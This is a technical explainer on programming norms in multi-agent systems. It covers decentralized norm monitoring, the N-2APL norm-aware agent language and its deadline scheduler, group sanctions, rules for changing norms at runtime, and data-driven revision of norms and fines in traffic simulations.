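The published example is not quite complete. Its update block replaces a car's old speed and position with new ones, so it requires an old record, and `b` has none for a car that has just arrived. Testerink notes that a real application needs an extra block for this. According to a hand trace, the obvious block, which only adds the new record in `b`, leads to another error. Segment `a` keeps its own record of the car at sensor 3, and therefore recreates the prohibition at every check. If the car passes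 sensor 1 of `b` at 78 and then speeds up to 110 where the limit is 120, segment `a` compares 110 with 80 and fines the driver. The arrival block should move the record instead:

```
update {
  head:          pass_sensor(Car,sensor1,Speed).
  precondition:  $a:passed_sensor(Car,Last), $a:velocity(Car,Old).
  postcondition: $a:-passed_sensor(Car,Last) ; $a:-velocity(Car,Old) ;
                 +passed_sensor(Car,sensor1) ; +velocity(Car,Speed).
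}
```

The prohibition already in `a` survives the deletion because the organization stores norm instances separately, and `a` checks it once against the speed at the border. It creates no new prohibition because the condition no longer holds.

Testerink's thesis contains no timings, but it identifies communication between organizations as the bottleneck, because the interpreter broadcasts every list of changes even to organizations that don't need it. With 50 segments, each car that passes a sensor would cause 49 messages. Sending changes only to the organizations named in them would eliminate most of these messages, but the broadcast also prompts the other organizations to check their norms. Without it, a norm that reads facts from another segment might go unchecked until the next local event or timed check.

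The language has no `viol⊥`. If an action affects segments `a` and `b` and leads to a forbidden state in `b`, `b` can undo its own part, but `a` may have processed many other actions by then. Undoing the action's effects in `a` could also remove facts that later actions produced independently. Testerink recommends ruling out a forbidden action in the precondition of its update block, so that the organization ignores it. This works only if the programmer knows in advance that the action is harmful.

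### Passing observations along

With labels, an organization requests information when a norm needs it. *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, by Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, studies a network in which monitors pass on what they observe without being asked. Each monitor has its own norms and directly observes certain facts. Observations travel one link per time step, so a fact reaches a monitor after a delay equal to the length of the shortest path from any monitor that directly observes it, or never if there is no such path.

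Their example is a priority lane for buses, taxis and cars with permits. A car in the lane must leave it or have a permit before traffic becomes dense. One kind of monitor observes the lane, another the traffic density and a third the permits. The density monitors have links to the other two kinds. With one monitor of each kind, the definitions give these delays:

| Monitor that holds the norm | Lane | Density | Permit | Detects a violation within |
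|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1 step | 0 | 1 step | 1 step |
| Lane | 0 | 1 step | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| Permit | 2 steps | 1 step | 0 | 2 steps |

The density monitor is the best place for the norm, even though it concerns the lane. Testerink and colleagues call a monitor perfect if it detects every violation immediately, delayed if it detects every violation eventually, and flawed if it may never detect some violations.

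A monitor with delayed observations detects a violation only if the norm is broken in every sequence of states that fits its observations so far. In one published example, a monitor observes a norm's condition and deadline immediately, but observes whether an agent has met the obligation two steps late. Suppose the priority lane's monitor has the same delay, a car with a permit is in the lane at step 0, and traffic becomes dense at step 1. At step 1, the observations fit both a permit holder and an offender, so a system that fined drivers at the deadline would fine permit holders as well. The monitor observes the permit only at step 2.

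The authors list scalability, parallel processing and "graceful degradation" when parts fail as advantages of decentralized monitoring. Graceful degradation depends on how the monitors are connected. If the density monitor in the table breaks down, the two remaining monitors can no longer combine the lane and permit data, so neither can check the norm. A direct link between them would help only if one of them could also get the traffic density from another source.

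Utrecht researchers continued this work in *Norm-based distributed controllers in a Multi-Agent System* (Baumfalk, 2015), *Distributed Controllers for Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, Dastani and Bulling, 2016) and Testerink's doctoral thesis, *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (2017). Judging by the titles, the subject widened from detecting violations to responding to them.

### One monitor or several

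A single organization suits the station and the conference better. All their actions already pass through one program in one order, so the organization can check each action against current facts and refuse it if necessary. However, every action has to wait in the same queue, and all regulation stops if the program does.

Dividing the monitoring work makes sense when the environment is spread out, produces more events than one program can process, or belongs to several authorities. It also adds messages and delays, and leaves fewer opportunities to block violations. The size of these drawbacks depends largely on where the borders are. Borders that few norms cross cause few queries, because a query is needed only when a norm being checked depends on sensors on both sides.

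Neither arrangement has to observe everything all the time. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado criticizes proposals for monitoring because they often assume that it uses no resources or that resources are unlimited. She presents a monitor that selects which of its resources to deploy. A road authority with a limited budget could choose where to put its mobile cameras in this way, but some violations would go undetected, which would lower the expected fine.

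The two arrangements can also be combined. Testerink gives a bridge opening during a traffic jam on it as one example of a state to rule out completely. He suggests restricting blocking to organizations that check their norms after every change and do not alter other organizations' facts. The bridge could have such an organization, with its own sensors for cars on the deck and sole control over the opening mechanism. This organization could then block the opening without waiting for any other segment, while the organizations along the rest of the road exchange observations and issue fines.

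## Programming agents that weigh the rules against their goals

The conference organization can notify Rita's program that a review is due and that lateness is penalized, but the program decides whether to write the review. An ordinary 2APL agent could respond to the message with a procedure call rule. It could not determine whether it would finish the review in time, or whether avoiding the penalty mattered more than its other work, because 2APL has no deadlines, plan durations or priorities.

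Alechina and colleagues added all three in N-2APL. They call an agent *norm-aware* if it can deliberate about its goals, the norms and the sanctions before choosing a plan. Such an agent may break a rule and accept the sanction if obeying would prevent it from achieving a more important goal.

### How a norm reaches the agent

The organization sends each new norm instance to the agent it applies to, as an event in one of two forms:

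```
obligation(rita, review(rita,p1), 5, late(rita,p1))
prohibition(rita, shared(p1), banned(rita))
```

The first event obliges Rita to bring about `review(rita,p1)` by hour 5. If she doesn't, the organization will add `late(rita,p1)`. The second forbids her to share the paper and sets a ban as the penalty. Prohibitions have no deadline here.

The obligation becomes a goal with a deadline, `review(rita,p1) : 5`, alongside the goals Rita's programmer wrote. The agent stores the prohibition separately and checks its plans against it. Each norm's priority is how important it is to the agent to avoid the sanction, so the agent values the review only as a way to avoid the sanction.

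Rita's program could look like this, with names chosen for illustration and times in hours instead of milliseconds:

```
Beliefs:
  short(p1).  long(p2).

Goals:
  emergency_over : 3

Preferences:                       % 1 is the most important
  emergency_over -> 1,
  banned(rita)   -> 2,
  late(rita,p1)  -> 3,
  late(rita,p2)  -> 4

PG-rules:
  emergency_over <- true     | { [ @home(help(),_) ] }        : 2
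  review(R,P)    <- short(P) | { [ @conf(review(R,P),_) ] }   : 3
  review(R,P)    <- long(P)  | { [ @conf(review(R,P),_) ] }   : 4
```

Suppose the program also has a quicker review plan that forwards the paper to a student, which makes `shared(p1)` true. Rita's agent rejects this plan because avoiding a ban has higher priority than avoiding a late review. If the programmer swapped the two priorities, the agent could forward the paper and accept the ban.

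The agent predicts such violations from the expected effects that its programmer lists for each external action. If the programmer forgets to list `shared(p1)`, the agent detects no conflict, and the organization still punishes the agent. The check also covers every action in a plan, including those in branches that may never run, so a plan that forwards the paper only if Rita falls ill counts as a violation even while she is well.

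The organization chooses the sanction, but the agent's programmer decides how much weight the agent gives it. *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (Dybalova, 2017) describes an implementation in which the programmer must also list every possible sanction in advance. A road authority that raised a fine from 100 to 250 euros would have to wait for each agent's owner to add the new amount. This removes part of the advantage of external norms, which an authority can otherwise change in one place.

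### What changes from 2APL

| Part of the language | 2APL | N-2APL | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | May combine several facts | One fact, with an optional deadline | Goals and obligations take the same form |
| Planning goal rule | Gives a plan | Gives a plan and the time it takes | The agent can check the plan against the deadline |
| External action | Effects not listed | Expected effects listed | The agent can find the prohibitions a plan would break |
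| Atomic plan, written `[π]` | No other plan runs meanwhile | No other *atomic* plan runs meanwhile | Choosing plans stays fast |
| Atomic part of a larger plan | Allowed | Not allowed | Choosing plans stays fast |
| External actions of different plans | Take turns | Run in parallel, except between atomic plans | One plan's duration does not depend on the others |

Atomic plans are plans that would interfere with one another, such as two plans that both move the agent. Alechina and colleagues give the example of reviewing a paper, which may need undivided attention and so rule out reviewing a second one at the same time. The reviewer can still eat a sandwich on the train while reading.

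The language assumes that the programmer knows in advance how long each plan takes. External actions take up most of that time, since updating a belief takes almost none. A plan without a specified deadline has a deadline of infinity.

### When a set of plans fits

Before it can choose, the agent has to know which plans it could carry out together. Four quantities describe each plan π:

| Symbol | Meaning |
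|---|---|
| ne(π) | When π will next run |
| et(π) | How long π takes in total |
| ex(π) | How long π has already run |
| dl(π) | The deadline of π |

A set of plans is *feasible* if it meets three conditions:

```
1.  Every plan can finish in time:
        ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π)  ≤  dl(π)

2.  No two atomic plans π and π′ overlap. They would overlap if
        ne(π) < ne(π′) + et(π′)   and   ne(π′) < ne(π) + et(π)

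3.  While an atomic plan π is running, any other atomic plan π′ waits:
        ne(π′)  >  now + et(π) − ex(π)
```

The third condition means that the agent cannot pause an atomic plan to run another, though it can abandon the plan. Suppose Rita's agent is one hour into the review of `p2`, which takes four hours and is due at hour 9. A more important two-hour task then arrives, due at hour 3, and the agent drops the review. The obligation remains among its goals, so under the published rules it can adopt the review plan again and run it from hour 3 to hour 7. But the new plan starts from the beginning, and the first hour of work is lost.

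A feasible set might still contain the wrong plans, so Alechina and colleagues add a second standard. A feasible set is *preference-maximal* if at least one of these is true of every plan the agent left out: the plan could not meet its deadline even alone, it clashes with chosen plans that all have the same or higher priority, or it would break a prohibition of the same or higher priority.

The definition restricts only what the agent may leave out, so taken literally, it allows a set containing a plan that breaks an important prohibition. The scheduling algorithm rejects such a plan.

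### How the scheduler chooses

Each time a planning goal rule produces a new plan, the agent runs a scheduler over that plan and all its current ones:

```
for each plan, from the highest priority to the lowest:
    if it would break a prohibition of higher priority:   reject it
    else if it is not atomic:
        keep it if it can finish by its deadline
    else:
        insert it among the kept atomic plans, in order of deadline
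        keep it if all of them still meet their deadlines
```

Non-atomic plans run in parallel, so the scheduler checks each one separately. Atomic plans run one at a time, so the scheduler sorts them by deadline, earliest first. If any order lets them all finish on time, this one does too.

Consider Rita's three tasks at hour 0, all of them atomic:

| Task | Takes | Due at | Runs | Spare time |
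|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2 hours | 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 hour |
| Review 1 | 3 hours | 5 | 2 to 5 | none |
| Review 2 | 4 hours | 9 | 5 to 9 | none |

Everything fits, so the priorities make no difference. Now suppose review 1 takes four hours. After the emergency it would end at hour 6, an hour late. If it went first, the emergency would end at hour 6, three hours late. The agent has to give up one of the two, and the ranking decides which:

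| Ranking, highest first | Schedule | Given up | Type of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, review 1, review 2 | Emergency 0–2, review 2 2–6 | Review 1 | Selfish |
| Emergency, review 2, review 1 | Emergency 0–2, review 2 2–6 | Review 1 | Selfish |
| Review 2, emergency, review 1 | Emergency 0–2, review 2 2–6 | Review 1 | Mixed |
| Review 1, emergency, review 2 | Review 1 0–4, review 2 4–8 | Emergency | Mixed |
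| Review 1, review 2, emergency | Review 1 0–4, review 2 4–8 | Emergency | Social |
| Review 2, review 1, emergency | Review 1 0–4, review 2 4–8 | Emergency | Social |

The agent keeps review 2 under every ranking because that review has the latest deadline and fits after either of the other tasks, so only the relative ranking of the emergency and review 1 affects its choice.

Alechina and colleagues take the types in the last column from BOID, an earlier agent design. A *social* agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and a *selfish* agent does the opposite. The selfish Rita still writes review 2 because she has time for it. The social Rita abandons a family emergency to avoid a late review, though few conference chairs would expect her to. Most programmers will probably want a mixed ranking, with some goals above some sanctions.

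An agent that can't finish review 1 by hour 5 doesn't write it at all. The organization will impose the sanction whatever the agent does after the deadline, so the scheduler drops the plan. If the chair would rather have a late review than none, the program needs a second norm that takes effect when the agent violates the first.

Traced by hand, the published pseudocode appears to contain a mistake. For the fourth ranking in the table, the scheduler first places review 1 at hour 0. It then tries the emergency, which has an earlier deadline, and delays review 1 to hour 2 to make room. Review 1 would now end at hour 6, so the scheduler rejects the emergency, but it never moves review 1 back to hour 0. It then places review 2 at hour 6. An agent following these times would miss all three deadlines. Dybalova's thesis gives the same steps, though her interpreter may work differently. The fix is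 to assign start times only at the end, running the kept plans one after another in order of deadline.

### Why the agent counts as rational

Alechina and colleagues define two standards of rationality. A *perfectly* norm-aware rational agent commits to an optimal set of plans. If priorities are numbers, the optimal set is the feasible set with the highest total priority. If they are ranks, it is the feasible set with the most high-priority plans. Finding such a set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of plans grows. If all tasks have the same deadline, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack when they do not all fit.

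They therefore use a weaker standard, in which a *norm-aware rational* agent commits to a preference-maximal set. They prove that an N-2APL agent always does so, and that the time it takes grows with the square of the number of plans.

For atomic plans, the proof follows the order of the loop. When the scheduler rejects a plan because it does not fit, every plan it has kept so far has the same or higher priority. A clash with such plans is one of the accepted reasons for leaving a plan out. The scheduler never removes a plan it has kept, so the clash remains in the final schedule. Non-atomic plans do not need this argument because they do not compete for time.

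Under the weaker standard, the agent can make a suboptimal choice when plans have equal priority. In the paper's example, three atomic plans have the same priority. The first clashes with each of the others, but the second and third are compatible. The optimal choice is to carry out the second and third. The agent may instead carry out only the first, because the other two clash with it and have the same priority. The choice depends on which plan the scheduler checks first.

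The speed also depends on the restrictions in the language. Alechina and colleagues prove a theorem for each:

| If the language allowed | The agent would face |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions with deadlines | Plans that become permissible only after a certain time |
| Atomic parts inside larger plans | Parts that can start only after the earlier steps have finished |
| Atomic plans that exclude all other plans | A choice of which parallel plans to group together between atomic ones |
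| External actions that take turns | Plans whose duration depends on what else is running |

The first two lead to the problem of scheduling tasks that have both an earliest start and a deadline, which is known to be hard. The third leads to batch scheduling, which is also hard. The fourth leads to the same problem as the first two if the agent knows how long each action takes. If it does not, it may commit to plans it later has to abandon.

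These results explain why norms for N-2APL agents must have the narrower form described earlier, with no deadlines on prohibitions. But they describe how the worst case grows, and an agent with few plans may never encounter it. Ten atomic plans give only 1,024 possible selections, which a computer can test in a moment. A designer whose agents handle a few tasks at a time could therefore relax some restrictions, but would lose the general guarantee.

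### Ranked sanctions and fines

The weaker standard requires priorities to be ranks. Achieving one higher-ranked goal is always better than achieving any number of lower-ranked ones, and the same holds for avoiding sanctions. Alechina and colleagues defend this with the conference example, in which a reviewer may know that being late for a major conference is worse than being late for a workshop, but not whether it is as bad as being late for two workshops.

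That reasoning works for reputations but not for fines, which add up. Suppose Rita can earn 30 euros by finishing a report that takes eight hours and is due at hour 8. She also owes reviews that take two hours each and are due at the same time, with a fine of 25 euros for each late review.

| Reviews due | Finish the report | Write the reviews | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Earn 30, pay 25 | Earn nothing, pay nothing | The report |
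| Four | Earn 30, pay 100 | Earn nothing, pay nothing | The reviews |

No ranking produces the better choice in both rows. If the report ranks above the fine, the agent finishes the report even when that costs 100 euros. If the fine ranks above the report, the agent gives up 30 euros to save 25. A programmer could raise the priority of the fourth fine, but would have to know beforehand which review will be fourth.

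The organization cannot easily correct this. It could add a ban after the fourth late review, but the agent ranks only the sanctions attached to norms it has received. If the ban depends on a later norm, the scheduler ignores it until that norm arrives, and by then the four reviews are already late.

Ranks also leave out probability, so an N-2APL agent treats every sanction as certain. If a fine ranked high enough, the agent would buy a ticket to avoid it even if inspectors almost never imposed it.

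Ranking works well for sanctions that no number of smaller ones should outweigh, such as losing a licence. For ordinary fines, an agent would choose better by adding up the amounts, and with only a few plans it could do this by checking every selection of them.

### One shared store for agents and organization

The 2012 paper defined N-2APL but did not provide an interpreter. Dybalova and colleagues wrote one in 2013, starting from the existing 2APL software, and connected it to 2OPL. To the best of their knowledge, the result was the first framework in which agents deliberate about whether to obey the norms that a separate organization imposes.

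The two programs communicate through a *tuple space*, a shared store of records. Any program can write a record, read the records that match a pattern, or register to be notified when a matching record appears. Dybalova and colleagues chose a tuple space over messages mainly because it lets them connect other software, such as a game server.

A norm passes through the store in this order:

1. An agent acts, and the new facts go into the store.
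2. The store notifies the organization, which checks its norm schemes against the facts.
3. If a condition holds, the organization writes a norm instance with its subject, deadline and sanction.
4. The store notifies the agent concerned, which retrieves the record and converts the deadline to clock time.
5. The agent adds the goal or prohibition and runs its scheduler.
6. If the agent breaks the norm, the organization writes the sanction into the store.

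In this prototype, the effects of an action go directly into the store, bypassing 2OPL's update rules. The organization therefore detects an action only after it has happened, so it can punish the action but not block it. Dybalova and colleagues write that having 2OPL execute the actions would be straightforward.

The interpreter does not fully meet the 2012 definition because, according to Dybalova's thesis, an agent recognizes a forbidden state only while carrying out a plan, not when scheduling it. The agent can therefore reject other work in favour of a plan that it later has to drop. The 2012 proof assumes that the scheduler can predict violations, so it does not fully cover this implementation.

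### The GeoSense game

Dybalova and colleagues demonstrated the framework on GeoSense, a game that people normally play outdoors with smartphones. A virtual truck carries radioactive waste through a park or part of a city. Pursuers look for it by taking readings from 0 to 100, which are higher closer to the truck, and the truck can drop some of its load to mislead them. Coordinators see the whole map and place a virtual coin wherever they want a reading.

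The agents could not access the game server's rules, so the group rewrote them as norms. One norm prohibits the truck from being on any square marked forbidden, with a penalty of 500 points for a violation.

Another norm obliges a pursuer to take a reading at a coin within 15 seconds or lose 300 points. Its condition includes the current time, which changes every second. If the interpreter works like the loop described earlier, the condition holds again each second with a new value, and the organization creates another obligation with another deadline. A pursuer that arrives five seconds late could lose 300 points several times.

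The truck agent starts with 1,000 points at square (19,19). Its preferences are:

| Priority | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 3 | Reaching square (2,2) within two minutes |
| 4 | Avoiding the loss of 500 points |
| 5 | Dropping some of the load within one minute |

A lower number means a higher priority. If the way to (2,2) leads through a forbidden area, the truck enters it and accepts the penalty, but it does not enter the area just to drop its load.

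The game also shows the weakness of ranked sanctions. The norm creates one prohibition for each forbidden square, so a truck that crosses three of them loses 1,500 points, more than it started with. The agent's ranking compares reaching (2,2) with a single loss of 500 points, so the agent would make the same choice if it had to cross ten forbidden squares. The plan for reaching a square also has a fixed duration of one minute, however far away the square is.

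### Sanctions for a group

Some tasks need several agents, as when four pursuers have to surround a coin. Dybalova (2014), in *Programming norm-aware multi-agent systems with group norms*, extended the framework so that the organization can impose obligations on a group. A coordinator receives the group obligation and gives each member an individual one. If the group fails to meet its obligation, the organization divides the sanction among the members who did not do their part.

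In one of her examples, two agents must collect an object within two minutes, and the group's penalty is 1,000 points. If the agents that fail split the penalty evenly, an agent that fails alone loses 1,000 points, but if both fail, each loses 500. Each agent's sanction therefore depends on whether the other also fails, which neither knows in advance.

Dybalova describes optimistic agents, which plan for the smallest sanction, and pessimistic agents, which plan for the largest. Suppose each agent would accept a loss of 500 to achieve its own goal, but not a loss of 1,000. An optimistic agent then pursues its goal, while a pessimistic one helps to collect the object. If one agent is optimistic and the other pessimistic, the optimistic one loses the full 1,000.

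The prototype includes only pessimistic agents, to avoid confusing human players about the agents' intentions. Dybalova adds that group sanctions do not work in an open system, because an agent can leave the group to avoid its share of the sanction.

### What the group tested

The 2012 paper contains proofs but no experiments. The 2013 paper describes the GeoSense version with software agents only and reports no evaluation. The October poster *normHACing* (Dybalova, 2013) still listed tests with mixed teams of humans and agents as future work.

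Those tests never took place in GeoSense. Software agents played a virtual version, but the group gave up the game because phones reported wrong positions too often, and norms about places depend on correct positions. The tuple space software also often failed to send a notification when a new record appeared, which affected play enough that Dybalova replaced the software. An agent that isn't notified of an obligation cannot weigh it, but the organization can still punish the agent for missing the deadline.

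Dybalova tested the extended framework in Colored Trails, a board game that researchers use to study decisions. In the first study, 20 people played eight short games in pairs, with two software agents on each team. The team had to surround a chosen square, and a human or software coordinator assigned the positions by issuing norms. Teams reached the goal in 42.5 percent of the games.

The figures do not clearly support Dybalova's claim that the success rate improved with time. The average was 45 percent over the first four games and 40 percent over the last four, when humans did most of the coordinating. Software faults also spoiled some games by leaving agents stuck. Every team played under norms, so the study cannot show whether norms helped. It also did not test whether N-2APL's scheduler makes better choices than a simpler agent would.

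Work on norm-aware agents also continued in other languages. Alechina and colleagues had expected their extensions to be fairly easy to add to similar languages. In *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, Lee, Padget and colleagues, including Alechina, Logan and Dybalova, proposed N-Jason, a system that takes norms into account while the agent runs.

People in the Colored Trails study treated sanctions differently from the agents. They found it difficult to violate a norm even for the good of the team, partly because they saw any violation as bad and partly because they paid little attention to the size of the penalty. Dybalova deliberately included a conflict in which a player was both obliged to use a blue square and forbidden to use one. The software agents could resolve it by comparing two priorities, but one participant objected to the conflict and did not think of comparing the penalties.

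## Changing the rules while the system runs

In all the programs so far, the norms stay as the programmer wrote them. A conference chair who discovers halfway through that the reviewers have too much work would have to stop the organization, edit its program and restart it. *Programming Norm Change* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2010) gives the organization rules that change its norms while it runs.

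A change rule can act on the norm instances already in force or on the norm schemes that produce future ones. When a rule changes a scheme, the programmer also chooses whether the existing instances change with it. In simplified notation:

```
{ condition }  =>  instances:              [ old ]  [ new ]
{ condition }  =>  schemes:                [ old ]  [ new ]
{ condition }  =>  schemes and instances:  [ old ]  [ new ]
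```

Changing only an instance suits an exception for one person, such as an extra week for an author who is ill.

### A higher fee and a later deadline

Tinnemeier and colleagues contrast two changes at a conference. If the organizers raise the fee, people who have already registered should still owe the old amount, so the rule replaces the scheme and leaves existing obligations alone. If the organizers extend the payment deadline, the extension should also help people who have already registered, so the rule changes the scheme and the instances. With illustrative amounts and dates:

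| Change | Anna, registered before it | Ben, registers after it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee rises from 300 to 350 euros | owes 300 | owes 350 |
| Payment deadline moves from 1 to 15 June | pays by 15 June | pays by 15 June |

Agents that have already planned around a norm may be unable to comply if it becomes stricter. Rita's agent in the previous section scheduled a review for hours 2 to 5, ending exactly at the deadline. If the organization moved the deadline to hour 4 while she was writing, she could no longer meet it, whereas a later deadline would not harm her.

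In an interpreter like Testerink's, changing a norm scheme while leaving its old instances alone can produce a second obligation. In a hand trace, Anna is still registered when the fee rises from 300 to 350, so the condition of the new scheme holds for her too. She has no obligation to pay 350 yet, so the interpreter creates one on top of the 300 she already owes. One remedy is to store the fee with each registration, as in `registered(anna,300)`, and make the obligation refer to the stored amount. The fee is then a brute fact, and raising it needs no norm change.

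An extension can also come too late. If the organizers announce it on 2 June, the organization has already removed the instance and sanctioned anyone who missed the deadline. The change rule then has nothing to extend, and a separate effect has to cancel the sanction.

### From three reviews to two

The conference requires three reviews per paper. With 40 papers and 20 reviewers, that makes 120 reviews, or six for each reviewer. Assume that the organizers consider more than five too many:

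```
{ reviews_per_reviewer > 5 }  =>
    schemes:  [ three reviews per paper ]  [ two reviews per paper ]
```

The condition holds, so the organization lowers the requirement to two reviews per paper, and the load falls to four reviews per reviewer. This version of the rule is enough if the change happens before the chair assigns any papers. After that, the rule must also change the obligations that already exist. If each reviewer has a separate obligation for each paper, somebody must choose which 40 of the 120 to drop.

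The organizers might want the third review back if more reviewers volunteer. A rule that restores it whenever the load is five or less would apply immediately, because the load under the relaxed norm is four. The organization would restore the third review, find a load of six, relax the norm again and repeat the cycle. The restoring rule should instead be based on the load that three reviews per paper would cause. With 40 papers, it should apply only once there are at least 24 reviewers.

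### Splitting the page limit

In another example, the conference has received 12 papers, 4 of which exceed the 15-page limit. The organization responds by splitting the limit into two bands, 15 to 17 pages and above 17 pages. The new norms could charge for extra pages in the lower band and reject papers in the upper one.

Take paper 547, whose author has not yet uploaded the final version. The rule contains a variable `P` where the instance has a number. Matching the old instance gives `P` the value 547, and the organization uses that value in both new instances:

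```
before:  prohibition(author, longer_than(547,15), rejected(547))

after:   prohibition(author, between(547,15,17), extra_charge(547))
         prohibition(author, longer_than(547,17), rejected(547))
```

Here `between` means more than 15 pages and at most 17.

| Final length of paper 547 | Old norm | New norms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pages | accepted for review | accepted for review |
| 16 pages | rejected | extra charge |
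| 18 pages | rejected | rejected |

If the rule changed only the scheme, the old instance would remain. Under Testerink's loop, paper 547 would then have all three prohibitions, and a 16-page version would bring both an extra charge and a rejection. The four papers that prompted the change must be handled separately, because any rejection already recorded for them stays in the facts.

Authors could also exploit such a rule. If it took effect when a quarter of the papers were too long, three of the 12 authors could trigger it by agreeing to upload 18 pages each and then shortening their papers to 17. This would help them only if the organization rejected papers at a later deadline and not on upload.

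### Undoing a change

A reverse rule removes the norms that the change added and adds the ones it removed. Tinnemeier and colleagues examined when this restores the original norms. Set notation makes the condition visible, with N for the norms before the change, A for those the rule removes and B for those it adds:

```
after the change:        (N \ A) ∪ B
after the reverse rule:  (N \ (A ∪ B)) ∪ A
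```

Reversing the change restores N if every norm in A was in force beforehand and no norm in B was. The reversal fails if the change adds a norm that already existed. For example, the publisher may already have prohibited paper 547 from exceeding 17 pages, with the same sanction. Adding that norm again leaves the set of norms unchanged, but the reverse rule deletes the prohibition. The loss goes unnoticed while the 15-page limit is in force, but once the organizers lift that limit, a 30-page paper can get through.

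A reverse rule also restores only norms. It cannot refund a charge that an author has paid in the meantime, and it does not revive an obligation that the agent fulfilled before the change.

### What the programmer has to settle

Tinnemeier and colleagues leave the order of the change rules to the programmer. A second rule for the page limit might lower it from 15 to 12 because the printed volume is nearly full. If this rule runs before the split, there is no 15-page limit left to replace, and the limit stays at 12. If the split runs first, the second rule has no effect, and authors may pay to submit 17 pages. The programmer can keep the order from mattering by giving the rules conditions that are never true at the same time.

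Conflicts between the resulting norms are also the programmer's responsibility. Suppose a new norm obliges every author to add a two-page statement. An author who has a 16-page paper and cannot shorten it must either omit the statement or exceed the 17-page limit, and either choice brings a sanction. The organizers probably did not intend this.

Formal methods can reveal some consequences of a change before anyone applies it. *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change*, by Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, presents a logic for proving how new norms affect a system's properties. It covers adding norms but not revising or removing them.

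### Who may change the rules

Tinnemeier and colleagues have the organization decide on norm changes, using change rules that are part of the program and whose conditions apply to every agent alike. Agents could instead change norms themselves, for instance by voting, and they may notice problems that the programmer never anticipated. But in an open system, the agents with the most to gain could repeal the rules that restrain them, and some agents may be unable to reason about norms at all.

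Agents can still influence a change by altering the facts. For example, a chair could have an action that adds `extension_granted`, and a change rule could respond by moving the deadline. The organization checks who may perform that action, and the programmer fixes in advance what the action can alter. The organization can therefore make only changes that somebody foresaw, and it cannot evaluate whether a change helped.

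### Learning which norms to change

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz at Utrecht addressed that second weakness by having the organization collect data on whether its norms work. Their 2018 paper, *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, describes a city that wants short journeys and few accidents. The city can prescribe one of two navigation services to self-driving cars and one of three ways of managing junctions. It can also prescribe only one of these or neither, which gives 12 possible sets of norms. It can choose a different set for each of the four combinations of day or night and normal or extreme weather.

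The organization records the context, whether agents obeyed each norm and whether the city met its objectives. From these records, it estimates the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a model of how some variables affect the chances of others. When the estimates have settled and the average chance of meeting the objectives is too low, it takes the worst context and examines each norm there:

1. If the objectives do better without the norm, the organization disables or relaxes it.
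2. If the norm helps, but mainly when agents violate it, the organization relaxes it.
3. If obedience helps and the failures are best explained by violations, the organization strengthens or alters the norm.
4. If obedience helps but agents were already obeying, the organization leaves the norm alone or strengthens it.

One version of the method, pureBN, applies these steps to every norm. Another, stateBased, also considers how well agents obey the norms overall. Both then search for the available norm set that best fits the suggestions, and try a random untested configuration if none fits.

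The group tested this on a traffic simulation of Eichstädt, a German city with 450 streets and 1,200 intersections, with 600 cars by day and 300 at night. One car in ten was self-driving. Extreme weather cut the maximum speed by a quarter. The city met its objectives on days when trips averaged less than 2.5 times the optimal time and there were fewer than four accidents. The norms carried no sanctions, and self-driving cars followed a prescribed route 80 percent of the time.

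The 12 norm sets and four contexts allow 20,736 configurations, of which the group tested 84. They compared their methods with three searches that ignored the data on norms, starting from each configuration in turn:

| Required average chance of success | Acceptable configurations | Steps, searches without the data | Steps, pureBN | Steps, stateBased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 69 to 89 | 65 | 80 |
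| 0.40 | 8 | 19 to 24 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.37 | 15 | 11 to 18 | 3 | 0.8 |

The average of 0.8 revisions is the lowest possible, because 15 of the 84 starting points were already acceptable and each of the other 69 needed only one revision. At the strictest threshold, the data hardly helped, because the two acceptable configurations were unlike the rest and every method had to search most of the space. Even those two met the objectives only 54 percent of the time.

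The small number of steps matters because each one requires running the city under a new set of norms until the data settle. A search that needs 80 attempts might be acceptable in a simulator, but not on real roads.

### Adjusting the fines

Changing a sanction is often less disruptive than replacing the norm. Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, studied cars on a two-lane ring road with a speed limit and a fine of 0 to 3 units. "Brave" drivers want to go as fast as possible, and the rich, middle-class and poor ones will pay up to 2, 1 and 0 units to do so. Cautious drivers prefer to go slowly. The definitions give the share of drivers with a reason to speed:

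| Fine | Four types in equal numbers | 75% cautious | 75% brave and rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are upper limits, since a driver who wants to speed may be stuck in traffic. They also don't show which fine is best for the road as a whole, so the organization has to learn that from data.

The group's "synergy" strategy asks only whether the objectives do better when drivers obey the limit. If so, it tries the nearest untested fine that should reduce violations. The "sensitivity" strategy also estimates how much the violation rate has to change:

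```
needed change  =  (target − current chance of success)
                  / (chance when violated − chance when obeyed)
```

Suppose the road meets its objectives with probability 0.9 when drivers obey and 0.5 when they speed. If half of them speed, the overall probability is 0.7. Reaching 0.8 requires changing the violation rate by 0.1 / (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.25, from 50 to 25 percent. With equal numbers of each type of driver, that means raising the fine from 1 to 2. For a target of 0.9, the violation rate has to fall to zero. The sensitivity strategy then raises the fine directly to 3, while the synergy strategy sets it to 2 first.

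The simulated road had 40 or 100 cars, with or without a stopped car blocking the outer lane. The objectives were lap times under 2.5 times the theoretical time and fewer than 10 percent of cars at a standstill. A fined driver could not be fined again until completing a lap, which avoids the problem of repeated charges in the station program. Four possible fines in each of four contexts gave 256 configurations, and the group ran every search from each configuration, for two speed limits and three mixes of drivers.

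| Search | Average steps to an acceptable set of fines |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4.98 |
| Synergy | 14.73 |
| 10 nearest configurations, no data on norms | 31.48 |
| 20 nearest configurations, no data on norms | 36.25 |
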